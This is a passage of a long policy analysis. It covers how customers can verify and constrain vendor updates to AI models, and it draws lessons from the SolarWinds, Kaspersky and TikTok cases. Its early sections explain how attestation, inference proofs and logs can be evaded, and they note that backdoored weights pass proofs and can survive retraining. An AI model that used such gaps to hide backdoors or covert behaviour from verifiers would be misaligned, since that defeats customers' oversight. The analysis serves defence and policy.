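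Making the proof takes a lot of computation, because the vendor has to translate billions of steps of the model's arithmetic into a form that cryptography can handle. In 2024, Haochen Sun and colleagues reported that their system, zkLLM, could prove one run of a 13-billion-parameter model in under 15 minutes. A model of that size ordinarily answers in seconds, and leading models are many times larger. In November 2026, *The Provenance–Privacy Paradox* (Husain and Nguyen, 2026) reported that efficient proofs for neural networks and image processing still required a lot of computation.

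A customer might need proofs of only some answers. The vendor would have to commit to its answers before the customer picked some at random and demanded proofs of them. If 1 percent of the answers came from an altered model, checking 300 would have a 95 percent chance of catching at least one altered answer (1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 0.95). At 15 minutes per proof, this would take 75 hours of computing, which a bank or a ministry could manage for an occasional audit. Random checks would probably miss a single altered answer among a million, so the customer should also demand proofs of the answers that matter most.

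A proof covers only the calculation that the vendor committed to. If the commitment leaves out the system prompt, the vendor can change the prompt and still produce a valid proof. If the committed weights contain a backdoor, the proof will still be valid, because it shows only that those weights produced the answer.

The table shows what each of these controls can stop, with columns for the ways an update can cause harm. A hostile vendor and a government order share a column because a government would act through the vendor's own powers.

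| Control | Hostile vendor or government order | Rogue employee | Intruder | Mistake | Withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published file hash | Nothing | Nothing, if the change precedes the hash | Tampering with the download | Damaged files | Nothing |
| Signed weights | Nothing | Changes after signing | Changes made without the signing key | Damaged files | Nothing |
| Two approvers at the vendor | Nothing | Changes by one person | Changes through one stolen account | Errors the second person spots | Nothing |
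| Customer's approval | Flaws its tests find | Flaws its tests find | Flaws its tests find | Flaws its tests find | Nothing |
| Isolated customer-held copy | Remote changes | Remote changes | Remote changes | Unwanted updates | Loss of the installed copy |
| Ability to go back | Further harm, once discovered | Further harm, once discovered | Further harm, once discovered | Further harm, once discovered | Nothing, unless the customer holds the old copy |
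| Attestation and public log | Unlogged server software | Unlogged server software | Unlogged server software | Wrong version installed | Nothing |
| Proof of inference | Swapped weights | Swapped weights | Swapped weights | Some calculation errors | Nothing |

A flaw that the vendor puts into an official release gets past nearly all of these controls. Only the customer's tests might catch it before it causes harm.

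### Attacks on secure hardware

Attestation fails if someone can extract a chip's secret keys. In 2025, researchers disclosed two practical attacks, TEE.fail and Battering RAM, on trusted execution environments, the sealed-off areas of a processor that protect data from the machine's operator. Both use an interposer, a small device that the attacker fits between a memory module and its slot. According to *TEE Anchor* (2026), both exploit the fact that the processor's memory encryption always turns the same data at the same address into the same scrambled result. An attacker who watches the results change can work out some of the secrets behind them.

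The TEE.fail attack recovered a key at the root of Intel's attestation system, according to *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026). An attacker with such a key can forge a statement that a machine is running approved software. *TEE Anchor* attributes the weakness to the processor's encryption hardware, so a software update can't fully repair it. An older Intel design for consumer computers resisted such attacks because its encryption varied with every write.

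*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* demonstrates a software-only attack on AMD's EPYC Milan server processors. The attack exploits one flaw to run the attacker's code on the chip's security processor and another to read the secret seed from which the chip derives its attestation keys. Someone with the seed can sign a statement that the chip has the latest security fixes when it doesn't. The attack needs no interposer, so restricting physical access to a data centre would not stop it.

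*TEE Anchor* points out that machines in well-guarded data centres are harder to attack physically. That is a good defence against outsiders, but it does little for a customer who wants attestation to protect them from a vendor that runs its own data centre. Having a separate company run the machines helps, because the vendor would then have to collude with that company to attack them.

Apple's design assumes that a sophisticated attacker might break into a few servers. Only a small subset of servers can read each request, and the attacker can't choose whose requests reach the compromised ones. Where Apple requires a second manufacturer's attestation on Google's machines, a forged Intel attestation alone should not be enough. Researchers have shown that these hardware attacks work on the Intel and AMD hardware they tested, but no public evidence shows that anyone has used them against PCC,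 so they remain a possible risk for its users.

Secure hardware also needs updates. Google Cloud's *Release notes* recorded a vulnerability in the firmware of Intel's secure environment in February 2026 and one affecting AMD's in April. Attestation depends on firmware that Intel and AMD can change, so a customer that uses it to limit an AI vendor's power over updates has to accept that the chip maker has such power too.

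### When the approved software misbehaves

Even perfect hardware can prove only which software is running. Husain and Nguyen tested this limit using an Apple feature that certifies photographs as taken by a genuine iPhone camera. The phone sends the raw image to PCC, which turns it into a finished picture. The researchers could not install their own software on Apple's servers, so they built a small imitation of the system with two versions of the server program. Both versions processed the photograph, but one kept nothing and the other secretly stored a gradient, a set of numbers normally used to adjust a model's weights during training.

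The test client accepted both programs, because both had valid attestations and appeared in the log. The two programs returned identical files for all 27 photographs. When the researchers removed the secretive program from the log, the client rejected it, so the check was working.

The stored gradient was as good as a copy of a small version of the photograph. In the simple network they used, each neuron multiplies the input *x* by its weights and adds a number called a bias. For a single photograph, the gradients are related by:

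weight gradient = bias gradient × *x*

Anyone with both gradients can divide the weight gradient by the bias gradient to get *x*. If the bias gradient is 0.5 and the weight gradients for two pixels are 0.1 and 0.4, the pixel values are 0.2 and 0.8. The researchers recovered every 64-by-64-pixel input almost perfectly from about 48 kilobytes of stored data.

The experiment shows that a valid attestation and a correct answer do not establish that a program did nothing else. It is not evidence that Apple keeps users' photographs, and a real attack would be harder. The researchers approved both programs themselves, and nobody inspected the second one, although inspection is the main purpose of publishing software in a log. The imitation also let the program save data to disk. PCC's servers make their stored data unreadable at every restart and allow only pre-approved kinds of logs to leave, so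 a program that secretly saved data there would also need a way to get it out.

The same gap matters more for harmful updates, because a flaw in a model's weights is much harder to find than a line of code that saves a file. Apple protects PCC's model files against tampering the same way it protects PCC's code. But the research environment it opened in 2024 runs demonstration models, and Dittmar and colleagues found that the production model was not openly accessible. Outside researchers can therefore inspect the software around the model much more closely than the weights that determine its answers.

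## Kaspersky and SolarWinds: a feared misuse of updates and a real one

Properly signed software has also proved unsafe outside the laboratory. In 2020, thousands of organisations downloaded an update from SolarWinds, a Texas company, that had a valid signature but contained a backdoor the company didn't know about. (In conventional software, a backdoor is a hidden way for an intruder to control a machine.) Three years earlier, the US government had ordered its agencies to remove antivirus software made by the Russian company Kaspersky Lab. Officials feared that Russia would misuse the software's access and updates, but they offered no public proof that it had done so.

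### How a signed update carried a backdoor

SolarWinds sells Orion, a program that organisations use to monitor their networks. SecurityWeek reports that the intruders were inside the company's systems by 2019, if not earlier. They took over the build environment, the machines that turn source code into a finished program. In October 2019 they began testing whether they could add their own code, and between March and June 2020 they sent out infected updates. The US government attributes the attack to Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service, according to *Cybersecurity* (2022), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office.

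The intruders' tool waited for a build to start, replaced one source file with an altered copy, and restored the original when the build finished. A developer who read the source code afterward would have found nothing wrong. SolarWinds then signed the finished program as usual. Signature checks on customers' computers correctly confirmed that the file came from SolarWinds and hadn't changed since it was signed, but the intruders had tampered with it before then. A public log of releases would also have recorded the infected file as genuine. Reproducible builds might have exposed the tampering, because the clean source code would have compiled into a different file.

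A customer's own tests would probably have missed the added code as well, because it stayed inactive for up to two weeks after installation before it contacted the attackers' server. A tester who watched the new version for a few days would have seen Orion working normally.

About 18,000 of SolarWinds' 300,000 customers downloaded an infected version of Orion. Many never installed it, and some who did ran Orion on isolated networks where the malicious code could not reach the attackers, according to The Record's *SolarWinds says fewer than 100 customers were impacted by supply chain attack*. SolarWinds' *An Investigative Update of the Cyberattack* estimates that the attackers went on to hack fewer than 100 customers. The attackers chose high-value targets, and their victims included nine federal agencies, according to Industrial Cyber's *GAO scrutinizes federal responses to SolarWinds, Microsoft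 Exchange cybersecurity incidents*.

Everyone received the same file, and the attackers decided afterwards whose copy to use. Comparing customers' updates would therefore have revealed no difference.

The spying went unnoticed for almost nine months, iTnews reported in *SolarWinds says "fewer than 18,000" customers compromised*. A private security company detected it and told the government, according to HSToday. This is demonstrated harm, though the attackers mainly stole information and did not sabotage the networks they entered.

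An update can do great damage without an attacker. On July 19, 2024, a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. CrowdStrike withdrew the update in less than two hours, but technicians had to repair many of the machines by hand.

### The order to remove Kaspersky

On September 13, 2017, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) gave most federal agencies 30 days to look for Kaspersky products, 60 days to plan their removal and 90 days to begin it. The order, *BOD 17-01*, exempted national security systems and did not cover Kaspersky code inside other companies' products. The law allowed DHS to issue such an order in response to a "known or reasonably suspected" threat, vulnerability or risk, so DHS did not have to prove that anyone had misused the software.

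Jeanette Manfra, the DHS official responsible for cybersecurity, gave the department's reasons in written testimony, *Implementation of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) Binding Operational Directive* (Manfra, 2017). She grouped them under three headings: Kaspersky officials' ties to Russian intelligence, Russian laws that let the intelligence services compel the company's help, and the broad access that antivirus software has to a computer. She described the choice of an antivirus product as a decision "ultimately based in trust", and DHS no longer trusted Kaspersky.

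The third reason concerns updates. An antivirus program has to read every file and block other programs, so it runs with the highest privileges on the machine. It also constantly needs new virus descriptions, so a customer can't delay its updates for long without losing protection. A DHS memorandum, summarised in *Kaspersky Lab, Inc. v. United States* (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2018), described how the vendor, or a government acting through it, could abuse this position by installing malicious code disguised as a security update, copying a file on the pretext of inspecting it, or withholding an update that the customer needed.

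Elaine Duke, the acting secretary, wrote that the risks existed whether or not anyone had already used Kaspersky's products maliciously. She had also seen classified information, which she said further supported the order.

At a U.S. House of Representatives hearing that November, the chairman of the science committee asked Manfra whether Kaspersky products had led to any breaches. She first declined to answer in public, then said that DHS did not have "conclusive evidence" of a breach and was still investigating. About 15 percent of the agencies that had reported by then had found Kaspersky products, and she believed that in most cases the software had come bundled with something else. A Defense Department official testified that her department had already decided against Kaspersky because of intelligence she could not discuss in public.

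Kaspersky Lab denied improper ties to any government. In its *Complaint* (2017), the company objected that DHS had relied mainly on uncorroborated news reports, some with anonymous sources, instead of establishing the facts itself, and had given it no chance to respond until after issuing the order. The newspaper Tempo reported that in October 2017 the company offered independent reviews of its source code, updates and threat detection rules. A review could have shown whether the existing code was malicious, but DHS was worried about what Russia might make the company do later.

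### The files from an NSA employee's computer

The strongest public allegation of actual misuse came from the press. In October 2017, the New York Times reported that Israeli spies had watched Russian government hackers use Kaspersky's software to search for the code names of American intelligence programmes. Its sources were unnamed current and former officials, according to *Spy vs spy vs spy as Israel watches Russian hackers* (2017). The Wall Street Journal reported that the software had been used to take classified files from a National Security Agency (NSA) employee's home computer.

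Kaspersky Lab (2017) gave a different account after an internal investigation. In 2014, its software detected suspected malware on a computer in the United States and sent the company an archive for analysis. The malware belonged to the Equation group, a hacking operation that the company was already tracking. The archive also contained source code and four Word documents with classification markings. An analyst told the chief executive, Eugene Kaspersky, who ordered the archive deleted. The company denied sharing the files or searching for words such as "top secret". It suggested that someone else could have stolen the files, because the computer's owner had switched off the antivirus program to install a pirated copy of Microsoft Office and had infected the machine with a backdoor.

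Neither account can be checked from public evidence. Even by Kaspersky's account, ordinary antivirus software carried classified documents from an American's computer to a company under Russian jurisdiction, without anyone intending it to. Russia exploited that access if the Times was right, and could easily have done so even if Kaspersky was right. In both accounts the software collected files, and neither involves a malicious update like the one in the SolarWinds attack.

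### Congress's ban and the appeals court

In December 2017, Congress prohibited every part of the federal government from using any Kaspersky hardware, software or services starting October 1, 2018. The ban covered more products than the DHS order and extended to national security systems. The episode became the model for a procurement law that Congress passed in 2018.

Kaspersky sued over both measures. It argued that Congress's ban was a bill of attainder, a law that punishes a named person or group without a trial. The Constitution forbids such laws. The district court dismissed both suits in May 2018, and the D.C. Circuit affirmed the decision on November 30 in *Kaspersky Lab, Inc. v. United States Department of Homeland Security* (2018), in an opinion by Judge David Tatel.

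Everyone agreed that the law singled out Kaspersky, so the court had to decide whether it was a punishment. The most important part of the test compares the burden a law imposes with Congress's stated purpose. A serious mismatch suggests that the stated purpose is a cover for punishment, but Congress doesn't have to choose the mildest measure.

Congress was trying to protect federal computers. It had heard that Russia was able and willing to attack them and could get in through Kaspersky's products "with or without" the company's cooperation, which made Kaspersky's good character largely irrelevant. One expert had testified that Russia's surveillance laws could give it a way into government systems through the company even if nobody there was complicit.

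Tatel accepted that Congress could not know whether the software would have caused harm if agencies had kept it, but wrote that Congress did not have to "wait patiently for those threats to cause empirically provable consequences". He found the ban a reasonable response, given the "not insignificant probability" of a breach and the size of the harm it could do. It mattered that the government had stopped only its own use and everyone else could still buy the products, so the law amounted to "a customer's decision to take its business elsewhere". The federal licences in use in September 2017 were worth less than $54,000, or about 0.03 percent of the American subsidiary's annual US sales.

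Kaspersky proposed milder alternatives, and the court rejected each one:

- An expiry date would have left federal systems less well protected.
- Allowing the products if the company left Russia would have replaced one heavy burden with another.
- Debarment, the ordinary procedure for excluding a contractor, would have blocked new contracts but left installed software where it was.

Kaspersky also asked why Congress had not written a rule for every security firm operating in Russia. The court answered that Kaspersky was "in a class of its own", because the experts had warned about this company and Kaspersky had not identified another product as vulnerable to exploitation.

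Because the court was deciding whether to dismiss the case at the outset, it took notice of what Congress had been told without deciding whether it was true. It also never reached the merits of the challenge to the DHS order, so no court ruled on whether DHS had enough evidence. Kaspersky lacked standing, the right to bring that case, because Congress's broader ban would have remained in force even if the company had won. Venable's *Kaspersky Labs and DHS' Authority to Blacklist a Brand Name* (2018), a law firm's commentary on the district court's decision, called the ruling a reminder of the government's "extraordinary power" to exclude contractors it perceives as threats.

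### The Commerce Department's wider ban

Private customers in the United States could still buy Kaspersky's antivirus and cybersecurity products until 2024, when the Commerce Department barred the company from selling them. This was a far more severe measure because it overrode the choices of customers who were willing to accept the risk.

The department acted under a 2019 executive order on technology from "foreign adversaries", which include Russia and China. Holland & Knight (2024) lists the three findings that can justify a ban, usually shortened to "undue or unacceptable risk": an undue risk of sabotage to technology in the United States, an undue risk of catastrophic effects on critical infrastructure or the digital economy, or an unacceptable risk to national security or the safety of Americans. Officials don't have to find that the harm has occurred. According to Covington's *Commerce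 Department Issues First Final Determination and Prohibition Under the ICTS Rule* (2024), they must consider the threat, the vulnerability and whether some other measure could reduce the risk.

Kaspersky had more opportunity to respond than in 2017. The Justice Department referred the case to Commerce in August 2021. Commerce issued a subpoena in 2022 and sent the company its initial findings in October 2023, and Kaspersky answered in writing in January 2024. The Bureau of Industry and Security issued its *Final Determination* (2024) that June. According to that document, Kaspersky did not dispute that it had to comply with requests from the FSB, Russia's domestic security service.

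Commerce feared that Russia could insert malware through the company's updates, or hold back virus descriptions so that chosen customers stayed exposed to an attack. Kaspersky offered several kinds of protection, and the department found them all inadequate:

- Changes to its American operations and staff would still have left employees in Russia and elsewhere with technical access to customers' systems.
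- Limits on what employees could see depended on internal policies, which the company's leaders could change and its engineers could get around.
- Checks for malicious code would not have stopped the company from withholding updates, or from telling Russian hackers which devices had weaknesses they could exploit.

The last objection is the most persuasive, because inspecting updates can't reveal that one never arrived. Elsewhere the department faulted one group of measures because none was "completely effective", a standard that no security control meets. In other passages it asked only whether the measures addressed the risk "sufficiently", which is a more reasonable test. The department kept the appendix containing its detailed reasoning confidential because it includes business information, so outsiders can't tell which test the department relied on. The public document doesn't cite a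 case in which Kaspersky misused its software.

The ban still allowed Kaspersky to sell threat intelligence, training and advice that was purely informational, none of which gives it control over a customer's machine. It had to stop new sales of the banned products on July 20, 2024, and stop supplying updates for them on September 29.

Ending updates on the second date would also put customers at risk, because antivirus software without updates soon stops recognising new threats. This was one of the harms Commerce had said Russia could cause. Commerce gave customers about three months to find a replacement. Those who kept using the software would face no penalty but would bear the risk, according to JD Supra's *Commerce Department Bans Kaspersky*.

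In September, before the deadline, many American customers found that Kaspersky's software had removed itself from their Windows computers and installed UltraAV, a product from the American company Pango. Kaspersky had emailed customers that their protection would continue, and it defended the switch as a way to avoid leaving them unprotected. Many customers complained that nobody had warned them that a new program would be installed without their consent.

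The switch is some of the best public evidence for Commerce's technical argument. Kaspersky used its ordinary access to replace its security software on customers' computers with another company's program. The purpose was apparently benign, and the government's order had prompted the switch, but it left little reason to doubt that an antivirus vendor could install whatever it liked.

### From one company to a whole class: connected cars

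The U.S. Department of Commerce issued the Kaspersky ban, its first under the 2019 order, after investigating that one company. In December 2024, the department's *Securing the Information and Communications Technology and Services Supply Chain* (2024) made the procedure for such reviews permanent, replacing an interim rule in effect since 2021. In January 2025, the department applied the same standard of undue or unacceptable risk to an entire category of products, without first investigating each supplier.

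The rule covers two systems in passenger vehicles. The connectivity system links the car to the outside world by mobile network, satellite, Wi-Fi or Bluetooth, and the automated driving system can drive the car without a person's help. Carmakers may not import or sell vehicles whose software for either system comes from a company under Chinese or Russian ownership, control or jurisdiction. A similar ban covers connectivity hardware. Manufacturers controlled from those countries may not sell new connected cars in the United States, even if they build the cars there.

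Commerce reasoned that such a supplier could use its connection to the car to collect data about drivers and their surroundings, or to interfere with the car remotely. It also reasoned that the Chinese or Russian government could compel the supplier to do so. Modern cars receive software over the air, so inspectors at the factory can't know what software a car will be running a year later. As with Kaspersky's antivirus program, a car that was safe when its owner bought it could become dangerous through an update.

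Under one exemption, new cars may still contain software that a Chinese or Russian supplier developed before March 17, 2026, as long as no such supplier maintains or alters it after that date. The exemption spared carmakers the expense of rewriting a great deal of old code. It also makes the rule much stricter about a supplier's power to change code than about the code's origin. That makes sense if the main fear is a future order from Beijing or Moscow, but it is less reassuring if a supplier has already hidden something in the old code.

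The rule took effect on March 17, 2025. Its software ban starts with model year 2027, which includes cars now reaching dealers, and its hardware ban starts with model year 2030. Companies can apply for permission to make a prohibited sale if they can show they have dealt with the risk.

### How much proof to require

Waiting for proof would have worked badly against SolarWinds' attackers. They were inside customers' networks for months before anyone noticed, and the government could not recover the information they had copied. A victim of covert sabotage might not discover it until a crisis, when it would be too late for removing the software to help.

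The appeals court's reasoning resembles a calculation of expected loss. If *p* is the probability of a harmful attack, *H* the damage it would do and *C* the cost of removing the product, then removal is worthwhile when:

*p* × *H* > *C*

If removing a product would cost an agency $1 million and a serious breach would cost $1 billion, removal makes sense when the chance of a breach is higher than one in a thousand. No agency could measure a probability that small, so officials have to rely on judgment. The decision was easy for federal agencies in 2017 because few of them used Kaspersky and other companies sold good antivirus programs.

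This reasoning is weak because it can justify almost anything. If officials set *H* high enough, as they easily can when national security is at stake, even a tiny *p* will support a ban. The company also can't do much to rebut it. Kaspersky could open its source code to reviewers, but it could not prove that it would refuse a future order from the FSB. Commerce indicated that changes to Kaspersky's American business would achieve little unless the company cut that business's ties to its foreign operations.

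Every vendor is also subject to some government, and US authorities have issued orders to both Apple and Anthropic. If a European ministry judged vendors only by what their governments could force them to do, it would have grounds to exclude every American AI company.

The 2017 case against Kaspersky had better limits than the car rule. It rested on the company's unusually deep access to customers' machines, laws that could compel its help, its reported ties to the intelligence services, and a government that had already attacked American systems. The car rule relies on similar concerns about access, laws and a hostile government, but doesn't require evidence about the particular supplier. It therefore treats a software firm with no known ties to Chinese intelligence the same as one that works for Chinese intelligence, unless the firm's customers obtain special permission.

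Each measure would also do more harm than the last if it were mistaken. In 2017 the government risked losing a product it barely used, but the 2024 ban closed the American market to Kaspersky's main products, and the car rule requires a whole industry to change suppliers. Heavier restrictions should require stronger evidence, but the public evidence against Kaspersky in 2024 was still mostly about what Russia could do. The Commerce Department at least investigated for nearly three years and responded to the company's proposals before it acted.

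Excluding suspect foreign vendors would not have prevented the SolarWinds attack either. Russian intelligence got into federal networks through a trusted American company whose executives had no wish to help it.

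## TikTok: how the US Supreme Court judged a predicted threat

The 2018 ban on Kaspersky removed a little-used product from government computers. TikTok was a harder case because about 170 million Americans used it each month to publish and watch short videos. Its owner, ByteDance, has large operations in China. Like Kaspersky, ByteDance could change its software at any time, and US officials feared that a foreign government would direct those changes.

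The most important part of that software was the recommendation engine, which chose each user's next video. According to the D.C. Circuit's *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2024), the engine collected candidate videos, scored them with machine-learning models that estimated their appeal to that user, and ranked them. A global team that included engineers in China continually developed the engine. Staff could also promote a chosen video, which TikTok called "heating", or filter it out of people's feeds. Users saw only the resulting videos, so they could not tell whether a change in their feed came from their own habits, a new version of the model or someone's instruction.

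### The law and the two feared harms

In August 2020, President Trump ordered ByteDance to sell its American TikTok business and separately tried to prohibit dealings with the company. Two courts blocked the prohibition because it exceeded his emergency powers, and the Biden administration then negotiated with ByteDance over safeguards. When those talks failed, Congress passed the Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act, which President Biden signed on April 24, 2024. From January 19, 2025, the Act barred app stores and hosting companies from helping to "distribute, maintain, or update" TikTok in the United States. Violators faced fines of up to $5,000 per user.

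ByteDance could avoid the ban by selling TikTok, but the President had to approve the terms. He had to determine that no foreign adversary would control the app after the sale, and that the American business would have no operational relationship with ByteDance, including cooperation on running the recommendation algorithm. A change of shareholders was therefore not enough if ByteDance kept shaping the model.

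The government feared, among other things, that China would use TikTok to collect data on Americans. China had a long record of collecting such data elsewhere. According to the government, it had taken personnel files from a federal agency and financial data on 147 million people from a credit-reporting company. Former TikTok employees had also disclosed that staff shared American users' data on internal systems that ByteDance's employees in China could open, and press reports alleged that ByteDance employees had used the app's data to track particular Americans. Because Chinese law requires companies to help the intelligence services, officials predicted that Beijing would demand the data sooner or later.

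The other fear was that China would covertly manipulate what Americans saw, for instance about Taiwan. The government admitted that it had no specific intelligence that China had made TikTok do this in the United States. But it said that ByteDance and TikTok had censored content in other countries at China's demand, and it predicted that they "would try to comply" with a similar demand about American users. The D.C. Circuit found it striking that TikTok never directly denied having manipulated content on Chinese orders. But a company's silence in a lawsuit is weak evidence, and the court's opinion gives no example of the censorship abroad.

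Employees' misuse of data was thus the best-documented harm, while manipulation of American feeds was only a possible risk.

### Oracle's review of the code

TikTok had offered a way to keep ByteDance as the owner while limiting what it could do. Under TikTok's last draft of a national security agreement, in August 2022, a separate subsidiary would have managed American users' data, and the government would have had to approve the subsidiary's managers. ByteDance would still have written the source code, including the recommendation engine, but Oracle, an American cloud company, would have inspected it as a second approver. The government could have ordered TikTok to shut down the platform if it released unreviewed code or broke the rules on data. TikTok called this a "kill switch", though the government would have controlled it, not the vendor.

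TikTok's lawyers described the platform as "millions of lines" of code, according to CBS News. The Justice Department put the figure at two billion and cited Oracle's estimate that a review would take three years. TikTok's draft gave Oracle 180 days for its first review, so Oracle would have to review about 11 million lines a day if the department's figure was right. At the D.C. Circuit hearing in September 2024, the government's lawyer, Daniel Tenny, said the code changed 1,000 times a day. At that rate, ByteDance would make 180,000 changes during the 180-day review.

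These totals overstate the difficulty of the task, because reviewers use automated tools to search code and can concentrate on what has changed after the first review. TikTok argued that standard industry methods would speed up the work. But a thousand changes a day is still a lot for people to understand, and a saboteur can spread an attack over several changes that each look harmless. Reviewers also can't tell from the code how a trained model has learned to rank videos, since a model that ranks videos about Taiwan too low can run on exactly the same code as one that doesn't.

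The government argued that even a perfect review of every line of code would not be enough, because China could work through the platform's commercial features. Heating, in which an employee promotes a video by hand, seems an obvious example because it requires no change to the code. Officials also objected that some American data would still go to China, that they could not monitor whether ByteDance kept its promises, and that the subsidiary's staff would not resist pressure from the parent company. They concluded that the agreement depended on trust in ByteDance, which they did not have. TikTok carried out parts of the plan anyway and moved the American platform to Oracle's cloud.

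### The D.C. Circuit accepts both fears

TikTok, ByteDance and some users sued, arguing mainly that the law violated the First Amendment's protection of speech. In such cases, a court first decides how strictly to examine the law. Under strict scrutiny, the government must have a compelling reason and show that no milder measure would work about as well. Under intermediate scrutiny, it needs an important reason unrelated to suppressing speech, and the law must not burden substantially more speech than necessary.

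The D.C. Circuit upheld the law on December 6, 2024. Judge Douglas Ginsburg, who wrote the opinion, assumed that strict scrutiny applied and found that the law passed, since either feared harm was enough to justify it. TikTok called the fears speculative, and Ginsburg answered that the government "need not wait for a risk to materialize". He also relied on the court's Kaspersky ruling to reject the claim that Congress was punishing TikTok. Chief Judge Sri Srinivasan agreed with the result but would have applied intermediate scrutiny.

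Ginsburg gave great weight to the government's assessment because officials had studied TikTok for years and negotiated with it at length. He gave the government's view the same weight in the dispute over Oracle's review. He reasoned that both sides agreed on what Oracle would do and disagreed only about whether it would be enough, which was a matter of judgment rather than fact.

That distinction is less convincing for the code review than for China's intentions. Engineers can measure how many harmful changes a reviewer catches, so the parties could have planted harmless test changes in the code and counted how many Oracle found. A poor result would have strengthened the government's case, while a good one would have left it with its arguments about trust and commercial features. The challengers had asked for a special master, an expert who could recommend findings of fact, but the court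 denied the request as moot after deciding the case.

### The Supreme Court relies on data collection alone

The Supreme Court affirmed the judgment on January 17, 2025, a week after hearing argument and two days before the ban was to begin. No justice dissented. In its unsigned opinion, *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025), the Court assumed that the First Amendment applied, used intermediate scrutiny and based its decision only on the concern about data collection.

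TikTok did not seriously dispute how much data it collected or what a hostile government could do with it. It argued that China was unlikely to demand the data because China had better ways to get such information. The Court replied that judges owe "substantial deference" to the "predictive judgments of Congress", meaning its forecasts of events for which full evidence may not exist. Even if China had not yet used ByteDance to obtain Americans' data, Congress needed only a reasonable inference from substantial evidence that China might do so. China's long effort to collect data on Americans and its legal power over ByteDance met that test.

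Under this standard, Congress needs evidence, and a bare assertion that a company might someday misbehave is not enough. Congress doesn't have to estimate how likely the harm is or show that it is more likely than not.

TikTok argued that the law's second motive, fear of manipulation, was about the content of speech and should trigger strict scrutiny for the whole law. The justices didn't decide that question because they found that concern about data collection alone would have led Congress to pass the law. To explain why a law about data should forbid cooperation on an algorithm, they said that ByteDance used Americans' data to train the algorithm in China and, according to the government, had refused to stop. A ban on sharing the algorithm was therefore partly a ban on sharing the data.

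The Supreme Court neither endorsed nor rejected the D.C. Circuit's view that the danger of TikTok secretly changing its rankings was enough to justify the law. That danger is more relevant to hostile updates to AI models than the danger of TikTok leaking users' data, because secretly changing a chatbot's answers is much more like changing rankings than leaking data. The justices also stressed that their holding was narrow and that a law aimed at any other speaker would need its own analysis.

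Two justices wrote separately. Sonia Sotomayor thought the Court should have held, rather than assumed, that the First Amendment applied. Neil Gorsuch agreed only with the result. He welcomed the Court's refusal to endorse the manipulation argument, because what one person calls "covert content manipulation" another may call "editorial discretion". He seriously doubted that intermediate scrutiny was the right standard, but thought that stopping an adversary from harvesting the data of tens of millions of people was a compelling aim under any standard.

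Gorsuch also considered milder remedies, but wrote that criminal penalties for TikTok's American staff would not deter Chinese agents and that the software's size and complexity might make violations impossible to detect. He acknowledged that his confidence was limited after two weeks' work, and that he did not know whether the law would achieve its aim. He was pleased that the Court had ignored the classified evidence that the government had withheld from TikTok. The D.C. Circuit had also relied only on the public record, so both courts accepted the predicted threat without using secret evidence.

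### Who retrains the algorithm now

The ban hardly took effect. Trump returned to office on January 20, 2025, and told the Attorney General not to enforce it, then repeated the instruction in four more orders that year. *The Government's Astonishing Constitutional Claims on TikTok* (Rozenshtein, 2025) criticised the letters in which the Justice Department assured Apple, Google and other companies that they could keep doing business with TikTok. The law allowed one extension, of up to 90 days, and only if a sale was well advanced, but ByteDance kept control for another year. The delay is hard to reconcile with the government's insistence that only a sale would be enough, though it doesn't prove that Congress's forecast was wrong.

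In January 2026, a new company, the TikTok USDS Joint Venture, took over the American app. Oracle, Silver Lake (an investment firm) and MGX (an Abu Dhabi technology investor) each hold 15 percent. ByteDance holds 19.9 percent, just under the 20 percent at which the law would treat the venture as foreign-controlled. Two documents describe how the work is divided. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Application of the No TikTok on Government Devices Act* (2026), a Justice Department opinion, defends the arrangement, and *Procedural Motions (1) for Leave to File Amended Petition* (Tan, Reid and Doe, 2026), a petition in the D.C. Circuit, attacks it.

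| Task | Who does it |
|---|---|
| Owning the recommendation algorithm | ByteDance, which licenses it to the joint venture |
| Retraining, testing and updating it | The joint venture, using American users' data |
| Hosting the data | Oracle |
| Auditing privacy and security | Outside American specialists hired by the joint venture |
| Advertising, marketing and e-commerce | ByteDance's American subsidiaries |

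The Office of Legal Counsel concluded that ByteDance had not "developed" the current app, because the joint venture was retraining the app's most critical component. This view of retraining is generous, since Hubinger's team found that further training can leave a backdoor in place. Retraining in the United States removes ByteDance's control over routine updates, but it gives less assurance about what ByteDance had already built. The opinion also leaves unclear whether ByteDance will supply new versions of the algorithm under the licence.

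The office took its facts about the safeguards from a letter by the joint venture's general counsel. The outside audits, as the opinion describes them, cover privacy and cybersecurity, and would not necessarily detect an algorithm that favoured certain political videos. The opinion also calls the venture "wholly controlled by American interests", although it names MGX as one of the three investors who can be said to own it.

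In 2022 the government did not believe that Oracle could police ByteDance's code, but Oracle's position has since changed. TechYes quoted Trump's September 2025 plan as promising "intense monitoring of software updates, algorithms, and data flows" by American security partners, and pointed out that such monitoring would make little sense if ByteDance had really lost control of the algorithm. The government can reply that monitoring is easier when the owner is not an adversary. It showed its confidence in the arrangement in August 2026, when *Rescission of M-23-13* (Vought, 2026) allowed TikTok back on federal employees' government devices.

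The petitioners, who include two shareholders in TikTok's competitors and an anonymous former employee, argue that the licence is a form of cooperation the law forbids. They allege that the American and global businesses still share software, machine-learning models and staff, and that ByteDance's employees still obtain aggregated data about American users. The government planned to ask the court to dismiss the case.

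### Why a plaintiff needs more certainty than Congress

One of the shareholders, Garrett Reid, also uses TikTok. He lists among his injuries the risk that ByteDance, and through it the Chinese government, can see his personal data. The Supreme Court accepted that risk as a reason for Congress to act, but it may not be enough to let Reid sue.

A person who sues in a US federal court must have standing, which requires an actual or imminent injury of their own. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), lawyers, journalists and human rights groups challenged a law that let the government intercept the communications of foreigners abroad. They often spoke to people the government was likely to watch, and some had begun travelling to meet their contacts in person. The Supreme Court ruled against them by five votes to four because the injury they feared was not "certainly impending".

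Justice Samuel Alito's majority opinion identified five steps that would all have to happen for the plaintiffs' fear to come true. The government would have to target the plaintiffs' contacts, choose this law over its other powers, get a special court's approval, succeed in the interception and pick up the plaintiffs' own conversations. If each step had an 80 percent chance, given that the earlier ones had happened, the chance of all five would be 33 percent (0.8^5 ≈ 0.33). The travel costs did not give the plaintiffs standing either, because people could not create standing by spending money to avoid an uncertain harm.

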